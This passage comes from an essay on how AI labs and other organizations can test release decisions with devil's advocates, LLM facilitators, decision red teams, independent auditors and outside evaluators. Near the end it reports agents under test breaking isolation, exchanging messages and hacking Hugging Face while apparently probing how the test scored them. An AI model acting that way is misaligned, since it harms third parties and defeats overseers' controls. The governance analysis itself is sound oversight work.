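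The laboratory tasks also had a right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students to find the one candidate who was clearly the best. Once a group knows all the facts, it can find that candidate by counting good and bad points. Executives who have heard every relevant fact about a model can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so the experiments apply better to the factual questions within a release decision than to the judgment about risk.

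An even larger difference is that the participants usually had no stake in a particular answer. The students who chose a pilot entered a draw for a music voucher if their group found the best candidate, so their only material interest was in being right. Employees of an AI company, by contrast, may own shares in it. The study of 201 employees and managers makes it less likely that these results apply only to students, but its participants were not deciding about their own companies' products.

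Sharing information may not be enough to correct an interest-driven belief. Klocke cites an experiment in which people often kept their initial, wrong preference even after a discussion had given them all the information they needed to find the right answer. The participants had no money at stake, and people who do may be harder to persuade. A lab should therefore look for members with different interests as well as different opinions. For example, staff who handle incidents after a release have more reason than sales staff to worry about weak safeguards. The incident staff may also need protection if their superiors dislike what they say.

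### Language models as critics

Arguing against colleagues can strain working relationships, so researchers have begun to give the job to AI. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues added a devil's advocate based on a large language model to groups making risk predictions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents* reports that they found the AI could improve decisions under the right conditions.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 138 online groups of three strangers. Each group did a hidden-profile task in which it had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the discussion and could summarize it, encourage quiet members to contribute, or suggest an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. The facilitator did not know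 the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member.

Both versions of the facilitator raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 percent, a large improvement given that the facilitator had no information about the candidates. When the facilitator wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that were each known to only one member, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator.

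The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same facilitator also wrote summaries and encouraged quiet members. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so the facilitator could raise the success rate by helping members find the answer or by helping them agree. Groups with a facilitator were more likely to vote unanimously. Helping a group agree is useful when one member has found the right answer and needs to convince the others, but it could do harm in a company whose executives already agree too easily.

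The researchers excluded another 48 groups, about a quarter of the total, mostly because a member did not cast a final vote. They had set the exclusion rules in advance, but losing that many groups still makes the size of the effect less certain. They also cite earlier work in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

In most companies, some members of a group have power over others. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Payment created the difference in power, according to their earlier report on the system, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 Korean won and juniors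 one worth 15,000, and the seniors could decide whether the junior deserved another 5,000. The groups decided whom to promote or which contractor to hire, and the instructions gave the junior reasons to prefer a riskier option than the seniors preferred.

In one version, an AI system questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. Juniors rated their overall experience of the decision process at 4.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.79 without the AI. But the final decisions stayed largely the same, and across the experiment they matched the seniors' preferences about 80 percent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show whether following the juniors more often would have led to better decisions.

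In another version, juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer, but their ratings of psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Several juniors felt that the group had overlooked their views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The experiment had only 24 juniors, so the size of these changes is uncertain. But the senior's comment points to a problem that human devil's advocates also have: people find it easier to dismiss an objection when nobody in the room seems to believe it.

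An AI lab could avoid some of this problem by using a language model before the meeting instead of during it. The model could produce a long list of objections to a release, and staff could investigate them and present those they found convincing. The executives would then hear the objections from people who believed them and could answer questions about the evidence. If the lab uses the model it plans to release, it should also ask a competitor's model for objections, because the lab's model may be unable to identify some of its own weaknesses.

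## Running a red team against a plan or a safety argument

Executives can easily forget an objection after a meeting, whether a colleague or a language model raised it. A red team is a group assigned to find how a plan, system or argument fails. It has more time than a single critic and can ask for written answers.

AI companies mostly use "red teaming" to mean product red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Red-teaming a decision means attacking the reasons for going ahead, such as the belief that the company's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. Only the second kind tests interest-driven belief directly. An executive who wants to release a model can accept every fault the product testers report and still sincerely conclude that none is serious enough to delay the release, and a decision red team examines that conclusion.

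### Attacking each premise

Suppose a manager at an AI lab writes and owns a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manager argues that the lab can release a new model to all customers in June.

1. Give the red team a separate reporting line. It should report to the board, or to an executive who isn't responsible for the release, and the release managers should have no say in its members' pay or next jobs.
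2. Let the red team see the raw evidence while the safety case is still a draft. This includes test logs, abandoned tests and the staff who ran them.
3. Have the red team list the premises of the argument and attack each one in writing. For each premise, it should say what would show that the premise is false and whether anybody has looked.
4. Require the owner to answer each objection in writing, as an executive would answer a devil's advocate.
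5. Have the person who makes the final decision record what changed as a result, even if the answer is nothing.

Going through the premises one at a time can show that an argument is weaker than it seems. If the owner is 90 percent sure of each of three premises, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 73 percent. The finished record for the June release might look like this:

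| Premise | Objection | Owner's reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests would have found dangerous abilities | Staff tested a version from before the final round of training | Staff will repeat the main tests on the final version | Release moves back two weeks |
| The safeguards will hold | Only their designers have tried to break them | Another team will test them for ten days | Release depends on the result |
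| The lab can stop misuse quickly | Nobody monitors the system at weekends | An automatic alarm covers weekends, and it worked in two drills | Nothing |

The owner had a good answer in the last row, so that row is not a failure. But if the final column is "nothing" in review after review, that is a warning sign, as it is with a devil's advocate.

### Tests of intelligence techniques

Intelligence agencies have a lot of experience with formal ways of challenging a conclusion. After misjudging Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, American agencies made much more use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for questioning assumptions and considering alternatives. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece fits each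 explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour. This rule is supposed to stop analysts from collecting support for what they already believe.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. They randomly chose half of them to receive half a day of training and use the technique. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was among its members. The man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe (46 percent probability), although another tribe was larger.

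The training changed how the analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts and 8 of the 25 untrained ones took some account of how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the tribes. Fifteen trained analysts and only one untrained analyst checked whether their conclusion depended on their assumptions. Even so, 36 percent of the trained analysts chose the right tribe, compared with 33 percent of the untrained. The groups were so small that, by a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better, so the experiment rules out only a very large improvement.

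Only three of the trained analysts also used the sizes of the tribes, which are the outside view in this task, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. This is probably because the technique has no step for them. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Most counted the evidence in favour too, which Dhami and colleagues consider a better method because it doesn't throw away relevant information. A red team that uses a standard checklist could similarly overlook the lab's record on earlier releases if the checklist doesn't include it.

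The researchers argue that a technique that doesn't help with such a neat problem is unlikely to help with real ones, where the evidence is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. That is plausible, but the analysts had no stake in the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the technique would correct interest-driven belief. Dhami and colleagues suggest instead a method from a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, in which people imagined how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence against their view. A red team could ask the owner of a safety case whether the release would have been delayed if the model had failed a test that it passed, because if not, the test is poor support for going ahead.

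In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organization RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that none of the agencies whose staff they interviewed routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few earlier experiments had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced bias only among people with no professional intelligence background.

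Artner and colleagues also read 63 reports by American agencies and found signs of a structured technique in 18 of them. In their judgment, these 18 generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes than the others, which is not surprising, since many of them used a technique of writing alternative scenarios. They compared the reports with official standards for good analysis but did not check which ones turned out to be right. They also noticed that one report set out the arguments of two opposing teams without explaining whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise. A lab's red team should make this clear, because people respond differently to assigned critics and real opponents.

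### The bin Laden raid

These experiments tested people working alone on exercises. Evidence about red teams that advise real leaders comes mostly from individual cases, which participants usually describe after they know the outcome.

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Shortly before the raid, a small red team reviewed the evidence. According to officials' later accounts, the CIA's lead analyst was about 95 percent sure that bin Laden was there, while the red team's lowest estimate was around 40 percent. Obama treated the chances as roughly even and ordered the raid.

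The red team gave the president a second opinion, in numbers, while he could still cancel the operation. It may have lowered his confidence, but he went ahead, and the accounts don't establish what he would have done without it. Even a 40 percent chance of finding bin Laden could have justified the raid, because the United States had been looking for him for almost ten years.

Bin Laden was in the house, so the lead analyst's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and the 40 percent forecast gets 0.36, where lower is better. But one event can't show whose judgment was more reliable. A red team that gave 40 percent in each of twenty similar cases would be well calibrated if the target was there in about eight of them.

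### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent unit for about fifty years whose job is to check and contradict the assessments of other branches. Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, after Israeli intelligence had misread Egypt's intentions. According to the magazine Al Majalla, military intelligence created the unit the following year on the recommendation of an official inquiry. The unit is often called *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite turned out to be true".

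In September 2023, weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, most Israeli leaders believed that the group, which ruled Gaza, wanted to avoid a war. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel 12, he sent written warnings to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual strategy session on the 26th and at a meeting with the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations.

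This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to emphasize that he had been right. Other writers also report that he wrote two assessments that September, but the published quotations from his letter mention neither a large-scale invasion nor a date for the attack. To judge whether the leaders should have acted on his warnings, one would also need to know how often the unit had predicted attacks that never happened, because a unit whose job is to contradict the usual view will sometimes be right by chance.

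*7 October* (Bar, 2024) reports that by then the military had also reduced the unit's number of officers and its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that it had shrunk to a handful of staff. A less senior commander probably finds it harder to make generals reconsider, although nobody can say whether a larger unit would have persuaded them.

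Warnings also came from junior analysts and border observers, who repeatedly reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). One lieutenant colonel replied to a sergeant's warning, "It sounds imaginary to me." Hanauer and Connell blame leaders for refusing to question their assumptions, and they say that military intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge an established view. The belief that Hamas wanted quiet was also convenient, because leaders had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza to other threats. But Hamas also worked to deceive Israel, so the belief's convenience doesn't prove that it was interest-driven.

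The officer's warnings went to the right people before the attack, and some of them heard him in person. In his account, as reported, he doesn't mention that they had any duty to reply. If the head of military intelligence had been required to write down why he rejected the warning and what evidence would change his mind, he might at least have noticed how the junior analysts' reports related to it.

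### How companies weaken their red teams

AI companies can weaken their red teams too. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. They included employees of technology companies, outside contractors, university researchers and an expert who had advised on a government project. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year of experience. The researchers recruited the participants through social networks and personal introductions, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how common each problem is. The study does not report how often the testers' findings led to changes.

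These were product red teams, but a decision red team could face even more pressure because it criticizes the executives' own reasoning. The interviews and the Israeli case suggest several warning signs.

A red team that starts late has little chance of changing anything, because fixing a basic flaw by then means delaying the product. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four mentioned red teaming that began just before release. One contractor said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team found that a weather-prediction system had a basic design flaw that the defenders couldn't fix. Managers had at first thought some of the team's work might make good publicity, but after this discovery they angrily ordered the team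 to stop.

The scope can also be so narrow that the red team never reaches the important questions. At one social media company, each member of a four-person team checked an AI system's comments for an assigned list of keywords, and they discussed nothing beyond those lists. An engineer at an online retailer said her company tried only to avoid being the worst on safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. A decision red team has the same problem if it is allowed to question the test results but not the release date.

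Managers can also weaken a red team through its staffing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in such positions may find it hard to tell a senior manager that a plan is unsound. Another warning sign is critics moving to other work soon after writing an unwelcome report. A lab can check for this by comparing how critical red team members' reports were with where those members work a year later, though a few moves could be coincidence.

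Finally, managers may file the findings without replying to them. This is the easiest sign to check because the record will contain unanswered objections. The final decision-maker could refuse to approve a release until every objection has a reply, even if the reply is only that the lab accepts the risk.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. This would help with the problem of red teams starting too late, but it could make the team less independent. One of their interviewees warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers expect them. A lab could get some of the benefits of both early involvement and independence by having one permanent member follow the project from the start and adding people from other departments when the first draft of the safety case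 is ready.

### Decision red teams in AI labs

AI labs have published much more about red-teaming their products than about red-teaming their decisions. One exception is Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, introduced in January 2024. Its task is to look for ways Anthropic's safety methods and evaluations could fail. This is close to attacking the premises of a safety case, because a release decision depends on those methods and evaluations working.

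In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that there was a very low risk of its models sabotaging human efforts in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. It published two reviews of the report at the same time, one by its internal stress-testing team and one from outside the company. Readers could therefore compare the argument with the criticism, which is rarely possible for a company's internal decisions. But the report focused on Claude Opus 4, a model that customers had been using since May, so the review came too late to affect the original release. The internal reviewers also worked for the company whose argument they were judging.

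Anthropic could repeat the exercise with each of its regular Risk Reports. To make the exercise matter more, it could have the stress-testing team report to its oversight trust and finish its review before each major release. It could then publish the owner's reply to each objection and any change to the release date or conditions.

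## Setting up independent advisers and auditors: lessons from medicine, industry and technology firms

A company's internal red team depends on the company for its pay, even if it reports to the board. Organizations therefore also hire auditors and appoint outside advisers, but outsiders can have interests of their own, such as keeping the company as a client. Five choices largely decide how independent they are:

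- who selects the adviser, and who can dismiss them
- who pays
- what the adviser may see
- who may publish the findings
- whether the decision-maker must follow the advice or explain a refusal.

### Who selects the adviser and who pays

In most audit markets, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

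Plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

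The researchers worked with the regulator to design a new system and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
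4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

#### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to take readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

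The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. This is rare evidence that changing who selects and pays an auditor can change the audited organization's behavior as well as the auditor's reports.

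Most of the reduction, however, was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A few plants in the comparison group with extremely high pollution readings also affected the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half.

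The regulator's behaviour probably explains why only the dirtiest plants responded. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in less than 10 percent of cases. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

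#### How far the result applies

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, lenient ones would still get more work. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they check.

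Many of the auditors under the old system appear to have invented readings, which is strategic misrepresentation, so the trial doesn't directly show that the same changes would correct a sincere belief. The changes might still help, because the auditors Moore and colleagues studied leaned toward whichever side they imagined had hired them, and an auditor assigned by a neutral body has less reason to take a side. Repeat measurements can't settle a question of judgment, such as whether a risk is acceptable, but a company could have someone repeat a random sample of the tests behind the auditor's opinion.

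Evidence from finance also suggests that payment matters when the question involves judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Gujarat later adopted part of the system permanently. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial, the regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits a plant.

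### What the adviser may see

An auditor who is new to a company may not know where to look. Duflo's team suggests assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. American bank regulators have gone much further by stationing examiners inside the largest banks. According to a column in the trade publication Banking Exchange, regulators wanted examiners to watch a bank's daily work instead of relying almost entirely on written reports and a visit every year or two. Some bankers and examiners worried from the start that friendships would make the examiners less independent.

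Being close to a bank seems to give examiners more information. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied the confidential ratings that Federal Reserve examiners gave to 2,593 bank holding companies. They separated the part of each rating that public information could predict from the part that the examiners added. The examiners' part was 12 percent smaller when they worked off site, and 15 percent smaller when the bank's headquarters was more than 50 miles from the Federal Reserve office. The researchers conclude that supervision produces economically meaningful information beyond what banks disclose. But the examiners' part also includes their personal judgment, and some examiners are consistently tougher than others, so a larger contribution isn't always more accurate.

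#### When examiners begin to think like bankers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) defines cultural capture as regulators coming to share the industry's views, usually through shared education or experience. An examiner who has spent years among bankers may sincerely find their explanations reasonable. Cultural capture is close to interest-driven belief, although the belief serves the bank's interest more than the examiner's.

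The best-known account comes from a confidential report on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis. David Beim, a finance professor, wrote it after interviewing the bank's staff. He found that many people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result (ProPublica, republished by Common Dreams, 2014). Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors, and layers of review weakened their findings. One supervisor told Beim that he had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job (CU Times, 2014).

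These interviews are good evidence that staff saw a problem, but they don't show how often it changed a decision about a bank. Deference also had causes inside the Federal Reserve, such as inexperience and fear of superiors, and moving the examiners' desks out of the banks wouldn't fix those.

Regulators mostly respond by rotating examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks, moves its lead examiners to a different bank every five years. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that OCC examiners didn't have to document the internal discussions or contacts with a bank that led to important decisions, and that they had to delete drafts of key documents. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether the OCC had softened a serious finding after talking to the bank. GAO made nine recommendations, and the OCC agreed with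 one and disagreed with five.

Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), does not require the case managers who oversee large banks to rotate. GAO recommended such a requirement in 2024, after two large banks failed. Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026) describes a letter in which GAO repeated the recommendation.

Rotation is sensible, but it probably isn't enough. Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but false reports were still common. If capture can begin within three weeks, a five-year limit also comes very late. Embedded evaluators, including those from METR who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. They face the same trade-off. One compromise is to let evaluators work on site but have colleagues who have never worked there review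 their conclusions.

### Who may publish the findings

An adviser who reports only to the decision-maker has little recourse if the decision-maker ignores the report. Fiscal councils, by contrast, usually publish their work. They are public bodies that prepare or assess a government's economic and budget forecasts. Governments have an interest in optimistic forecasts because these make more spending or lower taxes look affordable.

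In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) used International Monetary Fund data and found that countries with a fiscal council tended to have more accurate and "possibly less optimistic" budget forecasts. In the published version, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) kept that cautious wording and also associated councils with greater compliance with budget rules.

The researchers are right to call the evidence tentative, because many councils are recent and they differ a great deal from country to country. Governments also choose whether to create them, so a government that already wants honest forecasts may be more likely to set one up. More accurate forecasts are a change in judgment, while better compliance with budget rules is closer to a change in decisions. But governments that set up councils may have been more willing to follow the rules anyway.

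Some councils may exist mainly for show, which would be decoupling. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, describes an index for distinguishing these councils from effective ones. The index takes account of whether a council has a broad mandate covering the accuracy of forecasts, can publish freely accessible reports, and can deal directly with the people who prepare the budget. These features allow a council to correct a misleading forecast in public, but a high score doesn't prove that a council has led any government to change its budget.

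### Whether the decision-maker must follow the advice or explain a refusal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often consults committees of outside experts before it decides whether to approve a drug. The meetings are usually open to the public and end in a vote, which the FDA does not have to follow. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examines all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The table shows how often the FDA acted in line with votes on new drugs.

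| Committee's vote | After one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column, which leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with new ones, shows that the FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs its advisers had opposed. Half of the approvals that followed a negative vote came after more than 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. New evidence may have supported the drug by then, so the FDA was not necessarily overruling its advisers, but it rarely asked them to review that evidence. In two other cases, the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the advisers voted to wait for the results of a trial, but the FDA approved the drug before those results were available.

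#### Why agreement does not show influence

The FDA's decisions matched its advisers' votes 86 percent of the time, more often than chance would explain. The advisers had favoured about 69 percent of the drugs, and after one year the FDA had approved about 63 percent. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would have matched about 55 percent of the time.

The FDA may have followed its advisers because they persuaded it, but Daval and colleagues offer two other explanations. The advisers may have predicted what the FDA was already going to do, since both were looking at the same evidence. Or the FDA, which can often choose whether to hold a meeting and how to word the question, may have organized the meetings to favour the decision it wanted. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, possibly because of their cost or because the FDA was becoming more selective.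 If the FDA consulted advisers only when it expected them to agree, it would almost always follow their advice.

An agency could also weaken its advisers' independence by choosing people who agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the voting members were temporary. The FDA's actions matched the temporary members' recommendations in 87.5 percent of meetings and the permanent members' in 80.7 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the FDA chooses its advisers this way.

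Here too, a record of what the agency intended beforehand would be a better test of the advisers' influence. Suppose an agency intends to approve 40 drugs, its advisers oppose ten of them, and it then rejects six of those ten. The six reversals suggest that the advice mattered, although other new information could have contributed. The 30 cases in which everyone agreed from the start give no evidence of influence, even though including them raises the agreement rate from 60 to 90 percent.

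#### Google's advisory council

Technology companies have tried outside advice with much less structure. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as the use of face recognition. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a product.

One member of Google's council withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against another member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

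The council never gave any advice, so we can't tell from its failure whether Google would have listened. It failed because of how Google had set it up. Google alone had picked the members, so critics saw each appointment as a statement of the company's values. Google was also not bound to keep the members for a fixed term, so it could close the council as soon as it became an embarrassment. A company could likewise close an advisory body whose findings it disliked.

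#### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon said it would follow the advice. The board seems to have changed Axon's decision, though Axon may already have had doubts about the technology. But in December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

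In 2022 the board spent months considering a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop mass shootings. This plan went well beyond the trial the board had opposed, because it would put drones in schools and other public places. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

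The board had several advantages over Google's council. It had met for years, knew the company's products and could make its disagreement public. But it couldn't make Axon explain its decision before announcing the plan. The members had to resign to put pressure on the company, so they couldn't advise on what it did next. It is also unclear how much the resignations contributed to the pause, since the plan had drawn a lot of criticism from others.

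Requiring Axon to reply to the board in writing might have helped, because the board could then have answered the company's reasons before the public announcement. Axon might still have gone ahead.

### Features to build into an advisory body

The evidence favours the following arrangements for a company that wants its outside advisers to affect decisions:

- **Selection.** A body with no stake in the result chooses the adviser, at random if there are enough qualified candidates. The adviser serves a fixed term that the company cannot end because it dislikes a finding.
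- **Payment.** The company pays the full fee into a separate fund before the work begins. The fund also pays somebody else to repeat a sample of the adviser's checks. The Gujarat trial supports this combination with independent selection, but not any one part on its own.
- **Access.** The adviser can see original records and question staff on site. The adviser keeps a record of important contacts with managers, including any request to soften a finding, and a colleague from outside the company reviews the conclusions.
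- **Publication.** The adviser may publish after a short, fixed period. The company can ask to remove trade secrets during that time, but it cannot change the conclusions.
- **Consultation and reply.** A written rule lists the decisions that require advice, so that managers cannot consult only when they expect approval. They record their intended decision before they see the advice, and must either follow it or publish their reasons for refusing before they act.

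The duty to reply has the weakest evidence, because no experiment described here tested it. A veto for advisers would be stronger than a duty to reply, but it would also give the company more reason to seek advisers who will never use it. A veto is therefore safest when the company has no say in choosing the advisers.

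## Giving outside reviewers a role in AI labs' safety decisions

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside reviewers work inside the company. Each company chose its own reviewers, and neither arrangement, as announced, lets a reviewer delay a release. METR has publicly disputed some of Anthropic's claims, but decisions that changed because of an outside review are much harder to find.

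### The Hugging Face break-in

Much of the pressure for outside review came from one incident. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably done it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

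METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Without the outside investigators, the public would have had to rely largely on OpenAI to explain what its agents had done.

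It is unclear whether the investigation changed any decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models on 18 August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The pause came before the outside reports, so the published findings can't have caused it, although the investigators may have told OpenAI what they were finding. The large run started two days after the reports came out. If OpenAI had written down in advance which findings would keep that run on hold, we could tell whether the reports affected its timing.

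One investigation also provides little evidence of how common such failures are. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would have them too.

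### Anthropic's Trust and its three tiers of access

Anthropic had started to change its rules before the break-in. Since 29 April, version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These rules give someone other than management a say, but Anthropic selects the reviewers whom the Trust approves.

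The Trust had not requested a review of the August Risk Report when Anthropic published it, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks the Trust should request one next time. It may have seen no need because Anthropic invited METR to review parts of the report. But a company that invites a reviewer can also choose which parts to have reviewed, and a request from the Trust could cover parts that managers would rather not have reviewed.

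Anthropic announced a broader scheme on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.
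2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
3. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Six METR staff are in this tier.

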